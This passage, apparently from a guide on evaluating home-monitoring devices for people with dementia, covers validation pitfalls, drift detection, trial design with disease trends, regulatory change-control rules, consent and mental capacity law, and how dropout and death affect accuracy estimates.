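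Researchers can easily break the rule in step 1 by accident. Bafaloukou and colleagues tested their agitation tool on people who were not in the training data, which is a strong design, but they rescaled each person's readings using that person's average over their whole time in the study. A system running in March wouldn't have October's readings. This rescaling also distorts a steady decline, because someone whose nights get worse for two years will look better than their own average in the first year and worse in the second. The effect on the tool's 71% sensitivity is unknown, but rerunning the analysis with only the data available at each point would show it.

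Reporting results separately for each stage of dementia matters because a signal doesn't always move in one direction as the disease progresses. Fletcher-Lloyd, Céspedes Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world deployment of remote sleep monitoring technologies reveals distinct patterns*, trained a program to estimate people's age from a sensor under the mattress, then compared the estimate with their real age. The gap was lower in people with mild to moderately severe dementia than in participants whose cognitive scores were close to normal, but higher in people with severe dementia. The study mostly compared different people, but if one person followed the same pattern, their gap would fall and then rise as their dementia steadily worsened.

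### Detecting drift

After the first test, *drift* can come from changes in the person, the home or the sensors. The most direct way to detect it is to label new data for short periods, such as one week of video every three months, and score the system in the same way as in the original test. People may tolerate this better than continuous recording. In *Longitudinal Remote Sleep and Cognitive Research in Older Adults*, 40 of 41 participants completed eight weeks of sleep recording and cognitive tests at home, and 21 of the 41 had Alzheimer's or Lewy body disease.

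A tester can miss a moderate fall in sensitivity even when a burst contains 30 confused spells. The tester should combine bursts from several homes and run an extra burst after events such as a change of medicine.

Between bursts, a control chart can show when a system's output has changed. Suppose the speaker gives an average of 14 prompts a week during a stable period. If prompts occur independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √14, or about 3.7. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the average are then about 3 and 25, and a count outside them is a reason to check. Real prompts tend to cluster, so it is safer to calculate the standard deviation from the recorded weekly counts.

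With such wide limits, a small, lasting change takes a long time to detect. If the average rises to 18 prompts a week, the count will exceed 25 only about once in 22 weeks. A cumulative sum chart detects the change sooner. Each week, the tester subtracts the usual 14 prompts and an allowance of 2 from that week's count, then adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. At 18 prompts a week, the total grows by about 2 a week and passes a limit of 15 after roughly eight weeks.

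Neither chart shows the cause. More prompts could mean that the woman is more confused, that she is drinking more coffee because it is winter, or that somebody has knocked the camera. Charts of missing data, picture brightness and drinks per week help tell these causes apart. An unchanged count doesn't prove that the system is accurate, since new misses and new false alarms can cancel out.

### Trials with a trend

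Changes in the person's condition also bias trials of whether the help works. Suppose a woman with dementia completes 0.1 fewer steps of a task each week as her condition progresses, and a prompting system truly adds 0.5 of a step. A tester records four weeks with the system off, then four with it on. The "on" weeks come four weeks later on average, and she has lost 0.4 of a step by then, so the system seems to add only 0.1.

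A better analysis estimates the trend along with the effect:

steps completed = starting level + trend × week + effect × (1 if the system is on, 0 if off).

With a single switch from off to on, the tester can barely use this model to distinguish a sudden benefit from a change in the trend's slope, so they should switch several times. The COACH study alternated two-week phases (off, on, off, on), so the "on" phases came two weeks later on average than the "off" phases. In this example, that difference would hide 0.2 of a step of the benefit. Using the order off, on, on, off instead cancels out a steady trend.

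For someone recovering from a stroke, the bias favours the system. They would have improved anyway, so a maker who compares the first month with the third can credit the system with that improvement.

### Long studies in people's homes

The UK Dementia Research Institute's Minder study, the source of Bafaloukou and colleagues' data, has followed people with dementia at home for several years. Its sleep research is large for this field, with 105 people with dementia and 1,567 from the general population. Fletcher-Lloyd and colleagues' program identified dementia with 69% sensitivity and 63% specificity in people whose data had not been used to train it. The figures rose to 76% and 75% when the program could leave uncertain cases undecided. These results are modest but useful evidence that a mattress sensor can pick out people who may need an assessment. They don't show that the sensor can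 track one person's decline, which the different paths at different stages suggest will be difficult.

The Institute has a stronger result for its night-time alerts, which perform a simpler task. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used door, motion and bed sensors with fixed rules to detect when someone left home at night or left a door open. Over 365 nights in 94 households, the system gave 200 alerts, all of them in 33 of the homes. The team confirmed that 91.2% were night-time outings, although 14.9% turned out to be routine activities. They don't report how many outings the system missed, or whether its accuracy changed during the year. An open door is also much easier to verify than confusion, and its meaning doesn't change as the dementia progresses.

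A newer project at the Institute will analyse the speech of people with dementia during automated phone calls. According to Serban (2026), recruitment began in late August 2026 and data collection will last at least six months, so there are no results yet. The team plans to add features to the service as feedback comes in. If these features change the conversations, people may speak differently, and the researchers will have to separate this effect from any change in cognition.

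Singapore's SINEW project (Sensors In-Home for Elder Wellbeing) aims to detect mild cognitive impairment. Since 2020, it has followed older adults using motion, door and bed sensors, a wristband, a medicine box that records each opening, and tags on keys and wallets. Digital Health Insights' *Home sensors could flag dementia earlier than doctors* (2025) reported early results from 87 participants, in which one method scored 0.91 for both precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity).

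*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, a later analysis of 81 participants by Subagdja and colleagues, reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 for weekly records. The researchers divided the records into ten parts and tested on each in turn, but they describe no step to keep each person's weeks in the same part. Without one, the training data for a typical test week would have included about 100 other weeks from the same home, since each person had about 112 labelled weeks. Each week's label came from the nearest yearly assessment, and most people's labels probably stayed the same for long periods, so a program could score well by recognising the household rather than signs of impairment.

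In one part of the analysis, Subagdja and colleagues did test change over time. They trained the program on every participant except one, whose diagnosis had moved between normal cognition and mild impairment, and then calculated that person's daily score. The score fluctuated, but they judged that it followed the clinical assessments. This is the right kind of test, and the next step is to repeat it for everyone whose diagnosis changed.

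To address this problem, the project's protocol, *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), proposes replacing the ordinary ten-part split with one that keeps each person's data together and another that trains on early periods and tests on later ones. Several of the team have worked on the SINEW analyses. Splitting by time won't be enough on its own, because a program that recognises a person can repeat last year's diagnosis and usually be right. The people who matter most for this test are those who develop impairment, and Moon and colleagues expect at least 60 of the planned 200 participants to do so within three years. By June 2025 they had enrolled 138 and had not begun the full analysis.

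The labels will also contain noise. One sign of mild impairment in the protocol is a drop of half a standard deviation in one area of cognition. If the test's reliability is 0.8, about one stable person in five would drop that far on a single retest. The protocol also requires other evidence, including reported difficulties and a clinical rating, which should remove many of these cases. Moon and colleagues are also considering quarterly labels estimated from each person's cognitive trajectory. These would give the program more to learn from, but a tester shouldn't score it against them because they are estimates rather than observations.

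SINEW withdraws participants once they are diagnosed with dementia, so it can't show how well the sensors work after that. Both projects mostly measure a person's condition, or their behaviour over a night or a week, and neither has shown that a detector of momentary confusion stays accurate for a year.

### Software that changes after release

A maker can lock a model, so that the same input always gives the same result, or let it keep learning. A locked model is easier to test but goes out of date as its user changes. A model that updates can keep up, but the original test result then applies only to an earlier version. Updating can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If the woman's daughter accepts every agitation alert without checking, and the wristband treats her acceptance as confirmation, the model will learn from false alarms as if they were correct.

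One compromise is to update in steps. The new version runs in the background for a few weeks while the old one still controls the system, and the maker releases it only if it does at least as well as the old one on both a fixed set of old recordings and a recent set of labelled ones. Testing on the old recordings shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, and testing on the recent ones shows whether it suits the users as they are now. The maker should also be able to restore the old version.

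In the United States, this fits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The maker of an AI medical device submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it covers without a new application. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the risks. The maker must also state whether each update will be the same for everyone or adapt to individual patients.

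For the kitchen device, a plan might allow retraining on new kitchen video, provided that sensitivity stays above 75% and false alarms stay below one a day when the device is tested on 30 people who were not in the training data. Detecting pain as well would be a new purpose, so the plan would not cover it. If all 30 people have mild dementia, however, an update could pass the test and still work poorly for users whose dementia has become severe.

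European law places more emphasis on monitoring the product after sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must collect and analyse experience with a device throughout its lifetime. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time after a death. They must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Slow drift may never cause a reported incident, which is a good reason to include labelled bursts in the monitoring plan.

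Once its postponed duties apply, the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, but changes that the maker planned in advance and that the original assessment covered will not count as substantial. Makers of systems that keep learning will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

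Neither set of rules specifies when a particular household needs a new test. The maker and the clinician can agree on a list like this one before installation.

| Event | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The maker changes the model, threshold or sensor | Rerun the stored recordings, then run the new version silently |
| The person starts a drug that affects pulse, sleep or alertness | Label a burst of data once the dose is stable |
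| Infection, delirium or a hospital stay | Stop updating the baseline; test again after recovery |
| The clinical stage changes, or a score moves by more than the reliable change | Repeat the accuracy test for the new stage |
| Somebody moves in or out, or the person moves home | Check the sensors and record a new baseline |
| A control chart passes its limit | Check the equipment first, then label a burst |
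| The result reaches its expiry date | Repeat the test even if nothing seems wrong |

Sometimes a new test isn't worth doing. If the woman no longer makes drinks alone, or no longer understands the voice, the device's written claim doesn't cover her any more, and the family should switch it off.

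## Consent, withdrawal and missing people in long studies

A woman who understands at the start of a year-long test of the kitchen device that a camera is filming her may no longer understand this by the end. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. She might be unable to weigh up a year of filming but able to decide whether to wear a wristband today, and she might manage either decision better in the morning than in the afternoon.

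*Mental Capacity Act*, guidance the UK's Health Research Authority updated in May 2026, explains the test for capacity used in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Researchers must assume that someone has capacity until they establish otherwise. They can't treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity, so a woman's agreement to a camera still counts even if her daughter thinks it's a terrible idea.

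### When a study outlasts consent

Consent generally stops being valid when a person loses capacity. Suppose a woman signs a consent form in January and can no longer understand the study by September. The researchers can withdraw her and destroy or anonymise her recordings, or they can keep her in the study under the rules of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. If she specifically agreed before losing capacity, they can also withdraw her and keep identifiable recordings that the research needs. The January form should ask for this agreement, because recordings of someone's face and voice are hard to anonymise.

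To keep her in the study, the researchers need approval from a recognised research ethics committee, and a university's own committee doesn't qualify. The study must concern her condition or its treatment. There must also be good reason to believe that a study limited to people with capacity would be less effective. A test of whether the device works in moderate dementia should meet both conditions.

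The committee also has to consider who benefits. If the study might benefit the woman, its burden must be proportionate to that benefit. If it can only produce knowledge that helps others, the risk to her must be negligible, and the researchers must not interfere significantly with her privacy or freedom of action. A study that consists only of silent running probably falls under the stricter rule, since the speaker never helps her. A door sensor would probably pass, but a camera that films her kitchen for six months might not. Researchers have a better case if they need only one week of video every three months.

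Capacity can also return, for example when delirium clears. The researchers must then explain the study to the participant and ask for consent. If the participant refuses, the researchers must withdraw them and destroy the data already collected, unless the participant agrees to let them keep it. For someone whose cognition fluctuates from day to day, the researchers should agree with the committee beforehand how often to ask.

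### Advance statements and consultees

Some people write down their wishes about research while they still have capacity. In England and Wales, researchers who know of a refusal must respect it, but they can treat an earlier agreement only as evidence of what the person would want, not as consent.

When a person can't consent to a study, nobody else can consent for them. The researchers instead ask a *consultee*, usually a relative or friend who isn't paid to provide care, what the person's wishes would probably be. If nobody suitable is willing, the researchers nominate someone with no connection to the project. The researchers make the final decision about including the person, but they must leave the person out if the consultee advises that the person would have declined.

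The Department of Health (2008), in *Guidance on nominating a consultee*, tells consultees to set aside their own views of the research. They should think about practical matters, such as whether sessions fall in the afternoon, when the person is most tired. The daughter who would receive the wristband's messages knows her father best, but she may find it hard to set aside her own views because she stands to gain if he takes part. The law doesn't bar her from advising, but the researchers could also ask another relative, or ask her to base her advice on what her father has said and done.

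In Scotland, by contrast, a guardian, welfare attorney or nearest relative signs a consent form. A study that covers both England and Scotland needs two separate approvals. In *Delirium superimposed on dementia in nursing homes*, the German researchers Molitor, Seiters and colleagues (2026) plan to follow about 300 residents and also require consent from each resident's legal representative.

Families' refusals also affect who is in the sample. *Response Facilitation in Dementia Care* describes a Dutch study with body sensors in which 33 nursing home residents were eligible, but the researchers excluded 12 because their families did not consent. They asked the remaining 21 residents before putting a sensor on them, and left it off anyone who didn't want it.

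### Refusing without words

Researchers can renew consent at set points instead of relying on one signature. *Exploring the experiences of people living with dementia in Dementia Friendly Communities* uses Dewing's process consent method. Its stages are preparation, establishing the basis for capacity, initial consent, continued monitoring of consent, and feedback. The researchers check consent again at the beginning and end of each part of data collection. For the kitchen device, sensible points to renew consent would be before silent running, before the speaker starts talking, before each new period of video, and after any hospital stay.

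Between those points, researchers have to watch how the person behaves. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, they may not do anything to which a participant without capacity appears to object, including by "showing signs of resistance", unless it is meant to protect the participant from harm or reduce pain or discomfort. If the participant indicates in any way that they want to leave the project, the researchers must withdraw them without delay. *Using a Transdisciplinary Approach in Learning Communities for Designing Wearable Stress Management* describes a similar rule. A professional caregiver who knew each resident well helped with the wearable and watched for distress, discomfort or resistance. Any of these would have counted as withdrawal of consent, but none occurred.

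Taking off a wristband is harder to interpret, because people also do it to bathe or sleep. Peterson, St Louis and Flannagan (2025) reviewed 58 studies in *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* and found that some researchers and care providers suggested or chose placing the device out of reach, such as on the person's back. This prevents gaps in the data but takes away a simple way of refusing. It would be hard to defend under the English rule, especially during silent running, when the device protects nobody. A fairer procedure is to leave the wristband off, offer it again later, and treat repeated removal as refusal. People may be more likely to remove a wearable when agitated, so the tester can lose the most useful recordings by respecting their refusal. The tester has to accept that loss and report it.

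### Care partners and visitors

Care partners sometimes want monitoring that the person doesn't. Peterson and colleagues describe a man who refused to wear a device on his wrist and said his wife was tagging him "like a dog". In another study, a woman said her husband would never have agreed to monitoring, even at the beginning, and that she would have had to do it without his consent. If she had wanted him to join a study in England, she could not have enrolled him while he had capacity, and her support would not have overridden his objections after he lost it.

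Cameras and room sensors also record people who have not consented, such as a friend who comes for coffee. Kadem and colleagues recommend settling privacy and consent in advance, for caregivers as well as residents. They also describe cameras that record only depth, so that nobody is recognisable. But annotators may then be unable to tell whether the resident is confused. Deleting the recordings of every visit would protect the resident's friends, but it would leave the device untested with a second person in the room. One compromise is to invite regular visitors to enrol, put a notice and an off switch by the door, and delete video of anyone who has not enrolled.

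### Using the system's inferences as evidence about capacity

The kitchen device may record that the woman lost track of her coffee 12 times last week. A relative who thinks she can no longer manage her money might want to use that record as evidence. It would be poor evidence, because only 30% of the device's detections are correct and making coffee doesn't test whether she can understand and weigh a financial decision. A week without detections wouldn't prove that she has capacity, either.

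Health Research Authority guidance doesn't discuss inferring a person's mental capacity from a device's records. The Mental Capacity Act's official Code of Practice dates from 2007 and has not been updated since, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. Researchers should therefore state in the protocol who may see the device's records and that the records won't be used to decide whether someone has capacity.

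If the device detects confusion more often in a participant, that could be a reason for a researcher to visit and assess her capacity to consent in person. But researchers should not withdraw people only because the device infers that they are confused. That would remove the people for whom it gives the most false alarms, which would improve the device's score.

### How people with dementia experience monitoring

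In the studies reviewed by Peterson and colleagues, some participants had no privacy concerns about being monitored or thought the benefits outweighed their concerns, and some felt that a device made them more independent. Others forgot what the device was for, which could leave them confused and agitated. Participants may therefore need to be reminded of its purpose long after they first consent.

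Researchers often don't ask people with dementia whether they find monitoring acceptable. Kadem and colleagues found that only 19 of 48 sensing studies investigated user experience and implementation; the other 29 covered technical development and validation. Even the 19 did not necessarily ask people with dementia. In the agitation studies that Farina and colleagues reviewed, much of the evidence on acceptability came from carers or the researchers' own comments. One team inferred that its sensors would be acceptable because they didn't interfere with people's activities, but had no data to show it. The survey *Understanding acceptance of contactless monitoring technology in home-based dementia care* asked informal caregivers which of seven types of sensor they would accept for a relative with dementia.

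Researchers can ask people directly about the technology they use, at least in mild dementia. In *A real-world feasibility study*, participants gave their views on an EEG headset, a tablet and a sleep headband that they used at home over a year. Between a quarter and a third of those with dementia said they slept worse with the headband. For *Stakeholder’s experiences of living and caring in technology-rich supported living environments*, researchers trained older people to interview tenants with dementia about the sensors and alarms in their homes. Tenants may be franker with these interviewers than with the person who installed the equipment.

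### Who leaves, and how that changes the score

In *A real-world feasibility study*, 16 of the 59 people with dementia stopped using the equipment, compared with 6 of the 60 people without dementia. The people with dementia who stopped tended to be older and to have had worse cognitive scores at the start. Half of them gave a change in personal circumstances as the reason, and seven felt overwhelmed by the technology and the demands of the study.

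In nursing homes, illness and death cause many of the losses. *Evaluation of the “Los Filabres” Protocol on Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms* started with 204 residents and ended a year later with 148, after 30 had died, 21 had gone into hospital and 5 had moved to another facility. Lindauer, Mooney and colleagues (2025) report in *Who withdraws from caregiver research and why* that 30.3% of care partners also withdrew from a telehealth study. If the father's daughter withdraws and nobody else can charge his wristband, he may have to leave as well.

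Suppose 40 people start a test of the kitchen device and 24 finish, with an average accuracy of 85% among the finishers. If the device would have been 60% accurate for the 16 who left, its accuracy for everybody is

(24 × 85% + 16 × 60%) / 40 = 75%.

The table shows how the result depends on that guess.

| Accuracy assumed for the 16 who left | Accuracy for all 40 |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (best possible) | 91% |
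| 85% (same as the finishers) | 85% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 0% (worst possible) | 51% |

The bounds of 51% and 91% require no assumptions about the people who left, but they are too wide to be much help. Working backwards from the lowest acceptable result is often more useful. To meet a buyer's requirement of 80% overall accuracy, the device must have been at least 72.5% accurate for those who left. The tester can then use those people's last few weeks of recordings to check whether that is plausible.

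Bounds can also show that dropout doesn't explain a result. In *A real-world feasibility study*, 8 of 40 people with dementia (20%) said at week 2 that they needed little or no support to complete sessions, compared with 15 of 34 (44%) at week 52. If six more people had answered at week 52 and all had said they needed more support than that, the later figure would still be 15 of 40 (38%), so most of the improvement can't be due to having fewer answers.

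### Death is different from dropout

A person who withdraws still has a cognitive state that the device could judge correctly or incorrectly, but a person who has died does not. Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman (2017), in *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death*, warn that methods which treat dropout and death alike describe an "immortal cohort", in which nobody can die. Their paper focuses instead on estimating results for the people still alive at each visit. In the Swedish twin study that Wen and colleagues analysed, 24% of the lung function measurements were missing because of death and 27% because of dropout.

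Suppose that 4 of the 16 people who left the kitchen test died, 5 moved into care homes and 7 withdrew but still make drinks at home. The device's written claim covers people in their own kitchens, so at the end of the year it applies to the 24 finishers and those 7. If the device is 60% accurate for the 7, compared with 85% for the finishers, its overall accuracy is (24 × 85% + 7 × 60%) / 31, or 79%. The tester should also report how well the device worked for the other 9 before they died or moved, since its mistakes may have contributed to a move.

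### Joint models and sensitivity analysis

A *joint model* estimates together how a measurement changes over time and when an event happens. In a device test, the measurement could be each person's monthly accuracy and the event could be leaving the study. If people whose accuracy is falling tend to leave sooner, the model uses that pattern to estimate their accuracy after they left. The estimate still depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the recordings, such as the assumption that accuracy kept falling at the same rate.

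A *sensitivity analysis* repeats a calculation under different assumptions. Gorbach, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations for Non‐Ignorable Dropout*, using data from the Betula study, which has followed memory and dementia in more than 4,000 Swedish adults. Their joint model linked memory scores to the risk of developing dementia. About 60% of the dementia cases began after people had stopped taking part, and the researchers knew of them only from medical records.

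Gorbach and colleagues filled in the missing memory scores under three scenarios: memory declined no faster after people left, it declined by an extra point a year (on a 76-point scale) in those who left after age 60, or the extra decline grew with age. They filled in each missing score five times per scenario to reflect the uncertainty, and never filled in scores after death. Worse memory and faster decline went with a higher risk of dementia in all three scenarios. But when they assumed more decline, the link between education and dementia became too uncertain to distinguish from no link, so that finding depends on how memory changed in the people who left.

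A tester could likewise assume that accuracy fell by 0, 2 or 5 points a month after someone left. If the device was 75% accurate for a man when he withdrew, its accuracy six months later would be 75%, 63% or 45%. A few real observations would be better than any of these guesses, so researchers could offer people who are tired of the equipment a smaller role, such as one clinic visit at the end of the year. Four of the 22 people who stopped using the equipment in *A real-world feasibility study* continued with other parts of the study.

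### Taking the device away

When a study ends, a family may lose help it has come to rely on. The Healthy Ageing Ecosystem for People With Dementia (HAAL) project gave households reminders, monitoring and alerts for three months, then removed the system. In *Posttrial Withdrawal Ethics in the Healthy Ageing Ecosystem for People With Dementia*, Johny and KR (2026) argue that this could make caregivers more anxious and disrupt routines they had built around the alerts. They recommend telling people about the removal in the consent form, reducing the help gradually, offering counselling and alternatives, letting people keep the system where feasible, and measuring the effects of removing it.

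The project's researchers had already done some of this. In *Authors’ Reply*, Amabili, Maranesi and colleagues (2026) explain that they told participants from the outset that the equipment would be removed, and provided counselling and information about other services. Funding and procurement rules prevented them from leaving the equipment behind. They also argue that a short, fixed period reduces the risk of dependency, and they plan to measure the effects of withdrawal in future projects. The harm that Johny and KR describe is plausible but has not been measured. The work they cite on distress after a trial concerns psychedelic treatment, which is very different from a reminder system.

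Participants may expect to keep a device that helps them. In *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, 15 of 16 patients and research participants thought people should be able to continue using a beneficial device after a study, provided it posed no undue risk. Researchers can't always promise this, even with enough funding. The maker of the sleep headband in *A real-world feasibility study* went into administration, which ended the sleep recordings five months early.

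The researchers could reduce the kitchen device's prompts over several weeks and, if the woman still agrees, keep recording after the prompts stop. This would show whether she manages as well as she did before the study. They should also remind her husband of the date the prompts will stop, in case he has started going to the shops while she cooks.
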